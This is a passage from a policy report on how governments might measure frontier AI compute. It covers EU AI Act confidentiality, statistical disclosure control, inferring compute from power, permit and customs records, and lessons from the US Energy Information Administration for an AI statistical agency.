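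*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a tiered system in the EU, in which more sensitive information goes to smaller audiences. The authorities get technical documentation, companies that build on a model get a separate set of information, and the public gets a summary of the training data. Secrecy also serves purposes other than protecting companies, and the European Commission's *Recital 167* lists national security and the integrity of criminal proceedings among them. The fifth paragraph of *Article 78* allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it adequately.

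In California, only staff with a specific need to know may see developers' reports about internal use. The state's yearly report on incidents may contain little, because the law defines incidents so narrowly. If there were only one incident in a year, officials would struggle to describe it without identifying the developer.

Unlike the other three laws, CIPSEA limits how the government itself can use the data. An agency may use the answers only for statistics, so a regulator couldn't fine a company because of what it wrote in a survey. That gives companies less reason to distort their answers.

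### How a total can reveal one company's figure

Suppose that four companies report compute of 60, 30, 6 and 4, in some convenient unit. Publishing the total of 100 looks harmless because it names nobody. But the second-largest company can subtract its own figure:

100 − 30 = 70

It now knows that the largest company has at most 70, which is only about 17% above the true figure of 60. An outsider who knew only the total would have an upper limit of 100, which is 67% too high.

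Statistical agencies prevent this through disclosure control, a set of rules that stop a published statistic from revealing one respondent's figures. Under the p% rule, which is common, an agency may not publish a total if one respondent could use it to estimate another's figure to within a set percentage. If that percentage is 20%, the agency has to withhold the total of 100.

The second-largest company's estimate of the largest is always the most accurate, so the agency needs to check only that one. The error in it equals the combined compute of all the remaining companies. The agency can therefore publish if

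compute of the remaining companies ≥ 20% × compute of the largest company

In the example, the remaining companies have a total of 10 (6 + 4), which is less than 12 (20% of 60). If they had 7 and 5 instead, the agency could publish the new total of 102.

An industry with few firms keeps failing this test because it has too few smaller firms to hide the largest one's figure. Frontier AI is likely to fail it often. In Epoch AI's historical data, a typical year had only three notable models with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run.

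Adding detail makes the problem worse, because splitting the total by country, or separating training from serving customers, leaves fewer companies in each group. Withholding only the risky number may not help. If the agency withheld one country's figure but published a world total of 130 and a figure of 30 for all other countries, readers could work out the missing 100, so the agency would have to withhold a second number as well.

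The rule also assumes that each company knows only its own figure, but AI companies can also read Epoch AI's estimates. If a public estimate put the two smallest companies at 9 combined, the second-largest could subtract both that and its own figure from the total. It would get 61 for the largest company, which is within 2% of the truth. Good outside data can therefore make official totals riskier to publish, though it also makes the public less dependent on them.

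### How many models exceed 10^25 FLOP?

A count of models avoids most of this difficulty because it doesn't add up anyone's compute. A reader who learns that a model used more than 10^25 FLOP can't tell whether it used twice that amount or 50 times as much.

The European Commission has the information to produce such a count. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the Commission, explains that since August 2025 developers have had to tell it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The AI Office has been receiving information from them since then, but the Commission gives no number. The law also requires the Commission to keep its list of systemic-risk models up to date once it has published one.

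As of early December 2026, no official list or count appears to be public. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) comes closest to giving a number when it refers to "a handful of companies". The public therefore still relies on Epoch AI's count of 33 models, which stops around mid-2025.

The AI Office probably has its own working list of developers of systemic-risk models. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that the office sent information requests to more than 30 developers in August and that the Commission did not publish all their names. Mätzler reports that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions, so the office must have had some way of deciding who they were.

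The European Commission does publish other lists. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a code on AI-generated content. But companies sign that code voluntarily and generally want people to know they have. A company may be less pleased to have its model listed as posing systemic risk.

Some caution makes sense because notifications can arrive before a model's release. If the official count rose during a week with no releases, rivals would learn that somebody was training a large model. The Commission could avoid this by counting only models already on the market and updating the count every three months.

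Unfinished rules are a weaker excuse for not informing the public. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal document gave low priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. But the Commission doesn't need those criteria to count the models that developers have reported as exceeding 10^25 FLOP.

An official count would probably differ from Epoch AI's even if both were accurate. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is V3 with further training, but it notes that some policy frameworks may count such variants separately. Both counts could miss models that developers never release. Huxiu points out that the AI Act's definition excludes models used for research before they reach the market, so the reporting duties may not cover a model that a company keeps for itself.

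### Could confidential reporting make developers less open?

In principle, mandatory reporting could leave the public with less information. A company that used to publish its training compute might instead report it only to the regulator and point critics to those filings. It might also worry that publishing one number would weaken its claim that similar numbers are trade secrets.

The evidence from AI so far doesn't show that confidential reporting leads developers to publish less. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute in 2023, before either the American survey or the EU's reporting duties existed. In November 2026, three months after EU enforcement began, OpenAI published its pretraining losses, and Anthropic published its own in December. These examples don't rule out an effect, because other disclosures might have been fuller without the law, and no law required the companies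 to report their losses to a regulator.

A better test would compare what developers published before and after their duties began with what exempt developers published over the same period. But most large developers want to sell in the EU, so the exempt group would be small and unusual.

Large companies' dealings with the AI Office also give little support to the idea that they are moving disclosures from the public to regulators. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that some smaller developers had been forthcoming with the office, while larger ones hesitated to share information, even through the training-data summary that the law requires. The larger developers seem to have been reluctant to inform regulators as well as the public.

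Published reports can also reach politicians who don't see confidential ones. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). OpenAI also informed the AI Office, but if it had told only the office, members of the Parliament might have heard much later or not at all.

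### Why developers want secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some figures private. A rival that knows how much compute went into a model can estimate how efficiently its developer trains, and plans for future training runs are even more sensitive. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, note that figures on AI use by industry or region could reveal gaps in the market to competitors. They also warn that detailed information about incidents and misuse could help attackers.

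A government might also fail to keep the material safe. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that when journalists asked how the Commission would protect its access to advanced models, its spokesman promised to take the necessary precautions but gave no specifics. A leaked compute figure would do far less damage than a stolen model, but a developer deciding how much to share has to consider how well the agency protects everything it holds.

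These arguments are weaker for old or basic facts. Meta published the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, and knowing a released model's compute helps rivals much less than knowing the plan for the next one. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can obstruct the AI Act's transparency duties by claiming that a system's basic functions are proprietary.

Stein and colleagues add that limited publication might encourage competition. They also note that commercial activity and public safety have conflicted when governments offered full confidentiality for monitoring products in use. Secrecy need not be the default. The U.S. Energy Information Administration treats all answers to about one in ten of its surveys as public and releases them company by company.

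### Ways to publish more

The simplest remedy is for the agency to ask permission. In the four-company example, only the largest company's figure is at risk. The best estimate anyone could make of the second-largest company's compute is 100 − 60 = 40, which is a third too high and so outside the 20% margin. If the largest company agreed, the agency could publish the total. A company that had already announced its own figure would have little reason to refuse.

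If it did refuse, the agency could publish a range. If the published range were 75 to 150, the second-largest company would learn only that its three rivals had between 45 and 120 combined. The agency would need to set its ranges in advance, because the midpoint of a range centered on the true total would reveal that total. However, the total could almost double without moving into the next range.

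Publishing a figure late makes it less useful to rivals, but also to everyone else. The computing power of newly sold chips has been doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a figure published a year late would be only about 40% of the current one. Researchers could still use it to correct old estimates, but an official planning next year's electricity supply would need a newer figure.

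An index shows how fast total compute is growing without showing the total itself. The agency could set the first year's total to 100 and publish 250 the next year if compute had grown 2.5-fold. A company can't subtract its own compute from an index unless it knows the real total, but a leak or a good outside estimate for any single year would let it calculate the totals for all the other years. An index would also mostly follow the largest company, which has 60% of the total in the example, so rivals would get a fair idea of how fast that company was growing.

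Researchers could work with the confidential data and publish only their conclusions. The U.S. Energy Information Administration lets researchers apply to use some unpublished survey data at its headquarters when the published data aren't enough for their statistical work. With similar access to AI developers' data, researchers could narrow the wide range of estimates for how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls, which would help governments decide when to change their thresholds. Officials would have to find researchers without close ties to developers and check that the results don't reveal confidential information before they are published.

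Companies can also combine data before handing it over. Stein and colleagues give the example of Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives aggregated data from payment companies. This keeps individual people's purchases private, and it could work well for data on how customers use AI. It wouldn't help with training compute, because the company's total is itself the secret.

The other option is to require developers to publish some facts themselves. The public then doesn't depend on officials to release information, which matters because the US safety institute stopped publishing its evaluations in 2026. The EU requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but compliance has been a problem. In December 2025, four months after the duty began, the European think tank Open Future reported in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that it had seen no meaningful summaries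 for prominent new models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral.

Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that the research group had found 39 by 7 August and thought another 20 models should have had one. On that preliminary count, about two-thirds of the models had complied. The timing suggests the prospect of fines helped, although the number of summaries doesn't show how informative they are.

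Required publication could also cover judgements that numbers don't capture. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) proposes a public classification of the decisions behind developers' safety claims, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. It would make those decisions visible without telling developers how to make them. If two companies both reported that a model had passed its tests, readers could see whether one had stopped testing much earlier than the other.

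A law could require developers to publish which broad band of compute each released model falls into: 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, 10^26 to 10^27, or higher. Rivals would learn little from such a wide band, but the public would learn a good deal, because Epoch AI's speculative estimates are much less precise. Anyone could then count the models above the EU's threshold without waiting for the Commission's list.

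## What can existing government records reveal about AI computing power?

Besides developers' reports, governments can use administrative records, which are data they already hold for another purpose. To build an AI data centre, a company has to get permission to build, secure a large supply of electricity and buy chips, which usually cross at least one border. Officials receive paperwork at each step. This paperwork is much better evidence of where computing power is than of how anyone uses it.

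| Record | Who holds it | What it shows | When it arrives | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export licences | US Commerce Department | Buyer, end user, quantity, value | Before shipment | Domestic sales, and countries that need no licence |
| Customs data | Customs and statistical agencies | Value of goods by type and country | About five weeks after the month ends, for US totals | AI servers share product codes with other computers |
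| Securities filings | Stock market regulators | Chip sales and capital spending | Within 40 days of the quarter's end, for large US companies | Private companies, chip numbers |
| Building and air-quality permits | Local and state authorities | Floor area, generators, turbines | Usually before construction | Which chips go inside |
| Grid connection requests | Utilities and grid operators | Location, power wanted, start date | Often years ahead | Many projects never happen |
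| Utility sales reports (Form EIA-861) | US Energy Information Administration (EIA) | Each utility's sales by type of customer | Up to about 21 months later | Individual sites |
| EU data centre database | European Commission | Installed power, energy and water use | Each May, for the previous year | Chips, and any public figures for single sites |

### Following the chips

American exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to certain countries, including China. The application names the buyer and the end user, so officials learn of a proposed sale before the chips ship. No outside group has comparable information. But the exporter may ship fewer chips than the licence allows, or none. By Epoch AI's figures, only 28% of AI compute is outside the United States, and licences cover only part of that because exports to many countries don't need one.

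Import records cover some of what licences miss. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's AI chips, so chips for American data centres are usually imported. But the international product code for computers, 8471, includes laptops as well as AI servers, so an analyst who uses the published totals has to guess the share that is for AI. Suppose a month's server imports are worth $10 billion. If AI servers make up 60–90% of this and cost $30,000–$40,000 per H100-equivalent, the shipments contain between 150,000 and 300,000 H100-equivalents.

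Customs officers can see more, because each declaration names the importer and describes the goods. Outsiders can see some of this information for sea freight, since American law makes ships' cargo manifests public. The law does not make aircraft manifests public, and companies often send goods as valuable as AI servers by air.

Securities filings are open to everyone, so governments have little advantage in using them. Nvidia's filings give its data centre revenue, and its biggest customers' filings give their capital spending. US accounting rules require a company to disclose when a customer accounts for at least 10% of its revenue, but not to name that customer. Capital spending is also a loose guide to chip purchases, because it includes other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

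### Following the electricity

Data centres keep diesel generators for power cuts, and regulators have to approve the emissions. Permit applications usually list the number and size of the generators, which puts a rough limit on the computing they can back up. For example, forty 3-megawatt generators could support about 86,000 H100-equivalents drawing 1.4 kilowatts each.

The EIA already reuses these permits. Through Form EIA-860S, it asks air-quality agencies in all 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories for their data on backup generation. The EIA started this as an emergency measure and proposed in March 2026 to extend it, according to a comment letter from State Attorneys General (2026). Because the form goes to the permitting agencies, data centres have nothing extra to fill in.

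Permit records show only the equipment a company applies for. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 35 gas turbines in aerial images of xAI's data centre in Memphis, while the company's permit application covered 15. On-site turbines also make utility records less complete, because a site that generates its own power buys less from the grid.

Requests to connect to the grid give the earliest warning of new sites, but developers often approach several utilities about the same project. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes special tariffs for large users and other measures to weed out speculative projects. These should make requests better evidence, since developers who must put up money are less likely to ask for power they won't use. To assign costs to the right customers, the US Department of Energy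 has also backed continuous tracking of whether projects start up or are delayed, shrunk or cancelled, according to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026). Forecasters could use the same records to calculate what share of requests turn into data centres.

For now, forecasts of electricity demand are imprecise. *Information Is Power* (Maksimov, 2026) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection that data centres' share of US electricity will rise from 4.4% to between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Maksimov argues that demand from computing is growing faster than planners can track it. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes standards for the grid, issued its rarest level of alert over how data centres draw power.

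The EIA's existing surveys were not much help in measuring AI computing power because they go to companies that supply electricity. A notice from EIA (2025) describes ten of them, including annual, monthly and daily ones. The most relevant is Form EIA-861, an annual survey of utilities and other companies in the industry, with public data back to 1990. A site that drew 1 gigawatt all year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours, enough to stand out in most utilities' sales. But the form puts data centres in the same category as shops and offices. It is also slow, and at the recent rate of growth, the computing power of newly sold chips increases about fivefold in 21 months.

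Under the European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report every year, apart from those used for defence or civil protection. A site with only about 400 H100s would meet that threshold. The reports cover energy, water, floor area and waste heat, but not the number of AI chips. The Commission publishes totals and keeps individual sites' figures confidential.

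### From a gigawatt to a training run

Suppose that permits and utility filings show a site with 1 gigawatt for its AI chips, including the servers around them and their cooling. Epoch AI's method for estimating power works out at about 1.4 kilowatts per H100:

1,000,000 kW / 1.4 kW ≈ 714,000 H100-equivalents

To get from chips to a training run, an analyst also needs their speed, their utilisation and the length of the run. An H100's peak speed is about 10^15 FLOP per second, and 40% is the middle of Epoch AI's typical range for utilisation. The length is a guess. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B would have taken about 80 days on 16,000 H100s, roughly the number it used, so 100 days is reasonable:

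714,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP

This is about five times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| Utilisation of 30% | 1.9 × 10^27 |
| Utilisation of 50% | 3.1 × 10^27 |
| Newer chips that need 0.7 kW per H100-equivalent | 4.9 × 10^27 |
| A run of 50 days | 1.2 × 10^27 |
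| Half the site still empty | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| Only a quarter of the chips used for the run | 6.2 × 10^26 |

All four unfavourable changes together would give about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer chips and 50% utilisation would give 6.2 × 10^27, more than 50 times as much. Even the lowest figure is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the American states' threshold of 10^26. A regulator can therefore use power data to establish that a site is large enough to train a model covered by these laws, but not that anyone has trained one there.

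The last row of the table is the hardest to check, because chips draw power whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions. Second-by-second power readings might help distinguish the two, because thousands of chips pause and resume together in a large training run, while customer demand rises and falls with the time of day. Annual totals don't show these patterns. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from serving customers, because much of the work in both is generating answers.

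Power data also don't show who is using the chips. An electricity bill for the New Carlisle site would identify Amazon but not Anthropic.

Reversing the calculation gives the smallest site that matters. Under the original assumptions, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 2,900 H100s and 4 megawatts, while 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 H100s and 40 megawatts.

### New rules for large electricity users

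The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act has just added to the US government's powers to collect such data. It passed the Senate by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). It became law on 3 December, as the White House announced in *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

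Most of the act is about permits and power lines. It also aims to make new AI data centres cover the electricity costs they add, which Associated Press' *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays* (2026) emphasised. Section 2114 is the important part for monitoring. Its heading is "Collection of data on computational load entities" in the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a version from before the vote. The law requires the EIA to add computing sites to Form EIA-861, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that cites the legal news service JD Supra. How useful this is will depend on how small a site the form covers and whether the EIA publishes figures for each one.

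Congress may soon narrow the law. On 3 December the Senate passed a follow-up bill, S. 5848, and the House is likely to vote on it around 8 December. Johnson (2026) explains in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* that the bill would free data centres from paying for grid upgrades if they mainly provide internet access or other communications services. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, warns that the exemption might extend to cloud companies and to services such as ChatGPT. If the data clause relies on the same definition, exempt data centres could also drop out of the statistics.

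The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission, has approved a proposal for utilities to keep a register of customers with loads of 50 megawatts or more. 商傳媒 links this rule to PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, so the register is probably regional rather than national. It would still be valuable, because PJM's area includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. NERC has also submitted reliability standards to FERC for computing sites that draw at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more. The standards are meant to prevent blackouts, but checking compliance could give grid officials detailed readings of how these sites use power.

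A 50-megawatt threshold is slightly too high for tracking AI. A 40-megawatt site could train a model above 10^26 FLOP in 100 days without appearing in the register, and a developer could spread a larger run over several such sites. The EU's 500-kilowatt threshold would cover these sites, as would the 1-megawatt threshold in a data centre survey that the EIA has proposed for 2027 (Voltgrid News, *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey*, 2026).

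### Why the records are hard to combine

Licence records may show how many chips a company bought, while county records describe the building and utility records show how much power it draws. Matching the three takes work, partly because companies often build through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names, such as Laidley LLC, which Meta used for its large site in Louisiana. Entering a shared identifier for each site on permits and utility forms would solve much of this problem at little cost.

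Legal limits are harder to remove. The Commerce Department must keep export licence applications confidential unless it decides releasing them is in the national interest, and a similar rule protects export declarations. CIPSEA, the statistical secrecy law, would stop a regulator from checking a data centre's survey answers against its owner's compute reports.

The EU has a version of this problem inside one institution, the European Commission, which runs both the data centre database and the AI Office. Its energy officials receive energy use by site, while the AI Office can ask developers for energy use by model. Comparing the two would be informative if a site had trained only one large model in the reporting year, but the database's confidentiality rules allow little use of individual reports for this purpose.

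Smuggling makes records wrong as well as incomplete. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, which smugglers had relabelled and misdescribed in shipping documents. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,300 chips, which would need only about 7 megawatts, so the receiving country's electricity records would be unlikely to reveal them.

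Data centres abroad are a larger gap in US records. An American company's data centre in the Gulf does not appear on Form EIA-861 or in any state's permits. The company's accounts include its spending there but may not show the location. If exporting chips to that country requires a licence, the licence identifies the data centre's operator but not necessarily the companies that later rent the chips.

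### Asking cloud companies who their customers are

Cloud providers know who rents their chips, so several proposals would have them identify large customers, much as banks must identify theirs. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed such a scheme in 2023, and the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a similar one that year.

The Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order a year later.

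A provider can measure a customer's use without looking at its code or data. Under the assumptions above, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs

10^26 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million H100-hours

At $2 an hour, this would cost about $140 million. Few customers spend that much, so providers would report few names and could leave ordinary businesses alone. The rule should count total chip-hours instead of the number of chips rented at once. Otherwise a customer could stay below the limit by renting fewer chips for longer.

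A customer could also split a training run between two providers so that neither saw all of it, but a government that received both reports could add them up. Chip-hours are no better than electricity use for distinguishing training a model from running it for users, though a provider could require its largest customers to declare which they are doing.

The biggest omission from a reporting rule limited to outside customers would be companies that train models in their own data centres, such as Google, Meta and xAI. A law could cover them by treating a company's own AI laboratory as a customer. Foreign cloud companies would remain out of reach unless their governments adopted similar rules or the United States made reporting a condition of selling them chips.

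### Who makes the best use of the records now?

Outside groups make the best use of public records, as Epoch AI's data centre tracker and chip sales estimates show. The EIA's collection of generator permits shows that a federal agency can compile scattered records, but the collection covers electricity, not AI.

Governments could estimate computing power better by using records they don't publish. Customs declarations and export licences would give one estimate of the chips a country has gained, and utility records would give another. Suppose customs data suggested 1 million new H100-equivalents in a year, while electricity records showed 700 megawatts of new AI data centres. At 1.4 kilowatts each, this is enough power for only 500,000. The other half could be in warehouses or have left the country illegally. Or the chips could be newer ones that need 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, in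 which case there would be enough power for all of them. Customs officials could find out whether the chips are newer by checking the models named in the declarations, which Epoch AI can't see.

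## Would a statistical agency for AI work?

Statistical agencies do work like matching customs declarations to electricity records. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) is a natural model for an AI agency. Congress created it when officials depended on companies for figures about a resource that had suddenly become a national concern. The EIA has also recently begun trying to measure data centres.

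### The oil crisis and the 1977 law

By 1970 eight federal agencies were collecting energy data, each for its own purposes, such as regulating electricity rates. Lawson, Holt and Ratner (2020) describe in *The U.S. Energy Information Administration* how this proved inadequate in October 1973, when Arab oil producers stopped exports to the United States over its aid to Israel. World crude oil supply fell by about 7%, and the average US price rose from $3.58 a barrel in 1972 to $9.07 in 1974. Officials considered rationing petrol without knowing how large the shortage was or where it was worst. Congress's auditors found that most federal energy statistics came out between a month and a year late.

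Much of the data also came from oil companies. John Conti of the EIA later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "everybody was skeptical" of figures from companies that had their own interests in providing them, according to openparliament.ca. But the industry did not oppose official statistics outright. An Exxon vice president testified in 1974 that the government already produced comprehensive figures on other parts of the economy and could do the same for energy. Having an independent agency confirm its numbers can benefit a company that nobody believes.

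In 1974, Congress gave officials the power to demand energy data, but it didn't create the EIA until August 1977, almost four years after the oil embargo began. A government that waited for a similar crisis in AI before setting up an agency would have to manage most of the crisis without the data it needed.

### What makes the agency work

Companies have to answer the EIA's surveys of energy supply, according to the American Statistical Association's *Energy Information Administration*. The 1974 law also covers sites that use a lot of energy, as Senator Elizabeth Warren's office pointed out in a March 2026 letter about data centres.

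The 1977 law, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Energy Information Administration*, makes major energy producers file a standard financial report at least once a year. The report covers revenue, profits, investment and the costs of activities such as exploration, so that analysts can compare companies. A similar form for frontier AI developers could list spending on training, experiments and serving customers separately.

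The EIA's supply surveys are used in more than 300 reports a year, some with hourly data. EIA's *Statement of Commitment to Scientific Integrity by Principal Statistical Agencies* calls for agencies to disclose the equations and assumptions behind their models and to release figures on dates set in advance. A minister can't quietly hold back an embarrassing number when the release date is fixed.

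Under the agency's best-known protection, its administrator can collect and analyse data without approval from anyone else in the Department of Energy. The administrator can also publish statistical reports and forecasts without getting their substance approved by any other federal official, including those in the White House. The US safety institute, which stopped publishing its evaluations in 2026, has no such protection.

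The protection for collecting data is weaker because it applies only within the department. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) still has to approve each new survey form.

The EIA also publishes long-term projections. Lawson and colleagues explain that it distinguishes these from forecasts because a projection shows what would happen under stated assumptions, usually that current laws stay in place. Critics complain that people treat the projections as forecasts when making investment decisions. An AI agency could project the stock of chips under several rates of investment without predicting which rate was most likely. It would probably face the same complaint, but outsiders could replace any assumption they disagreed with.

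EIA costs about $135 million a year. Its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* gives that figure for 2025 and 2026 and requests $135.37 million for 2027. The request would raise funding for surveys of how people and businesses use energy, the category that includes data centres, from $17.2 million to $24.6 million.

### The cryptocurrency survey

In early 2024 the EIA tried to find out how much electricity cryptocurrency miners were using. It estimated their share of US consumption at between 0.6% and 2.3%, Utility Dive reported. On 24 January the agency asked OMB for emergency approval of a compulsory survey, according to Baker McKenzie's *To end a lawsuit department of energy agrees to halt its survey* (2024). OMB agreed, and the EIA prepared to question 82 companies.

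Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, sued on 22 February. They argued that some of the data were proprietary and that the emergency approval broke the Paperwork Reduction Act, which normally gives the public time to comment on a new federal form. *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey* (Rowe, 2024) reports that they also accused the agency of bowing to political influence. On 23 February a federal court blocked the survey for 14 days, according to *NCLA Wins Order Blocking Dep’t of Energy’s Unlawful Demand* (New Civil Liberties Alliance, 2024), an announcement by the plaintiffs' lawyers.

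The two sides settled on 1 March, 37 days after the EIA's request. According to Orrick's *Energy Department discontinues crypto mining survey following settlement* (2024), the agency agreed to drop the survey and destroy any answers it had received. The court never made a final ruling on what the EIA may ask miners, so the agency kept its power to demand data. It lost the survey because it had hurried, which suggests that a statistical agency would struggle to react to AI developments within weeks.

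### The data centre pilots and Form EIA-872

The EIA has been more cautious with data centres. On 25 March 2026 it began three voluntary pilot studies (EIA 2026), using online surveys in Texas and Washington state, and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. The agency identified 196 companies in these areas and planned to ask each about at least one data centre. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, servers, cooling and the site.

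In April the EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, told Senator Warren in a letter (EIA 2026) that the agency planned a second set of pilots in at least three more states by the end of September, followed by a compulsory national survey. The agency was running the pilots under a standing approval from OMB, he wrote, which saved time but required participation to be voluntary. The pilot results would not count as official statistics. As of late November, Voltgrid News had found no published results from the first pilots.

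The EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November. It would cover every US data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, enough for nearly 800 H100s by Epoch AI's power figures. A data centre can be a whole building or a clearly separate part of one, according to 商傳媒. The survey would also cover campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, which should make it harder for owners to avoid the threshold by counting each building separately.

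The agency expects about 1,400 respondents, who would spend a combined 12,200 hours a year on the form. It values their time at $94.94 an hour, so the average cost per respondent would be about $830 a year. The public can comment until 26 January 2027. The EIA did not state in the notice whether companies would have to answer, although Abbey's letter described the planned survey as mandatory.

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* puts US data centre electricity use at about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, a figure that researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had to model. Form EIA-872 would let officials check such estimates. The survey would not separate AI from other computing unless the EIA asked about AI, and Voltgrid News found no list of questions in the notice. The EIA also plans to publish only totals, so local officials would learn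 nothing about a particular site.

### Surveys of businesses that use AI

Statistical agencies have more experience with adoption, because they already survey large numbers of businesses. The table compares three official surveys.

| | US Census Bureau | Eurostat, the EU's statistical office | UK Office for National Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it asks about AI | Every two weeks | Every year | Every few months |
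| Firms covered | Employers of any size | Firms with at least 10 employees | Firms of any size |
| What counts as use | Using AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks (until late 2025) | Using any of several listed technologies, such as image recognition | Currently using some form of AI |
| Earlier result | 3.7% in September 2023 | 8% in 2023 | 9% in September 2023 |
| Later result | About 10% in September 2025 | 20% in 2025 | 23% in September 2025 |

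All three show adoption more than doubling in two years, but they don't show that European firms are ahead of American ones. Eurostat leaves out the smallest firms, which use AI least. The American question covered only AI used directly in producing goods or services, so a company whose accountants used a chatbot could truthfully answer no.

In late 2025 the Census Bureau widened its question about AI use to cover any business function, and the reported rate rose from about 10% to about 17%. Much of that increase came from the new wording, which an official comparing early 2026 with early 2025 could easily mistake for a surge in adoption. The bureau had to choose between keeping its data comparable over time and measuring what people now mean by using AI. An agency that tracked AI developers would face this choice more often, because training methods change faster than office work.

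These surveys also count the firms that use AI but don't measure how intensively each one uses it. A bakery that asks a chatbot for one recipe counts the same as a bank that has automated its call centre. None of the surveys measures progress at the frontier. To measure that, an agency would have to question developers and the owners of data centres.

### Where the comparison with energy breaks down

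An AI survey would be cheap because only a few dozen companies train advanced AI models, while the energy industry has thousands of companies. The Commerce Department expected its quarterly reports to take 5,000 hours a year. At the EIA's hourly rate, that time would cost companies about $475,000, less than half the expected cost of Form EIA-872.

With so few firms, the agency would also need an answer from every one. If three data centres out of 1,400 failed to reply, statisticians could estimate their electricity use from similar sites, but no other company would be similar enough to stand in for one with 40% of all training compute. An AI survey would therefore have to be compulsory. Even if every firm replied, disclosure control would sometimes stop the agency from publishing a total.

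Energy statisticians can also rely on fixed units. To add up coal, oil and gas, the EIA converts them into British thermal units (Btu), which measure heat. US energy consumption rose from 77.9 quadrillion Btu in 1977 to 100.2 quadrillion in 2019, and the unit was the same size in both years. The H100-equivalent is a similar common unit for chips, although the conversion depends on the number format. A statistical agency could choose one format, publish the conversion rates and apply them consistently.

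AI capability has no standard unit of measurement. In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it calculates its index and METR added new tasks to its time horizon measure. Both had good reasons, and small research groups can make such changes quickly, but an official index is harder to change once laws or contracts refer to it. A statistical agency would do better to count chips, compute, spending and users, and leave measuring capability to organisations that run tests.

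The hardest problem is speed. If the EIA surveys data centres in 2027 about their electricity use in 2026 and publishes at the end of the year, the results will describe conditions 18 months earlier on average. At the recent rate of growth, the computing power of newly sold chips would quadruple in that time. Congress requires the EIA to survey manufacturers only every four years, though the agency now wants to do so annually.

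Official statistics can be timely. The EIA publishes weekly figures on petroleum supply, and the Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks. Thirty AI developers could fill in a short monthly form, since they already track how they use their chips.

Changing a survey's questions takes longer than collecting the answers. For a new compulsory survey, a US agency normally publishes one notice with 60 days for comment and another with 30, and then OMB decides whether to approve it. EIA published the first notice for a yearly survey of manufacturers, *Agency Information Collection Extension with changes*, in February 2026 and the second in May. If developers began spending most of their compute on a new kind of training, an agency might need half a year to add a question about it. It could ask sooner through a voluntary pilot, but the companies with the most to hide could decline.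 Congress could shorten the process for AI surveys, but companies would then have less chance to object to bad questions.

### Independence in law and in practice

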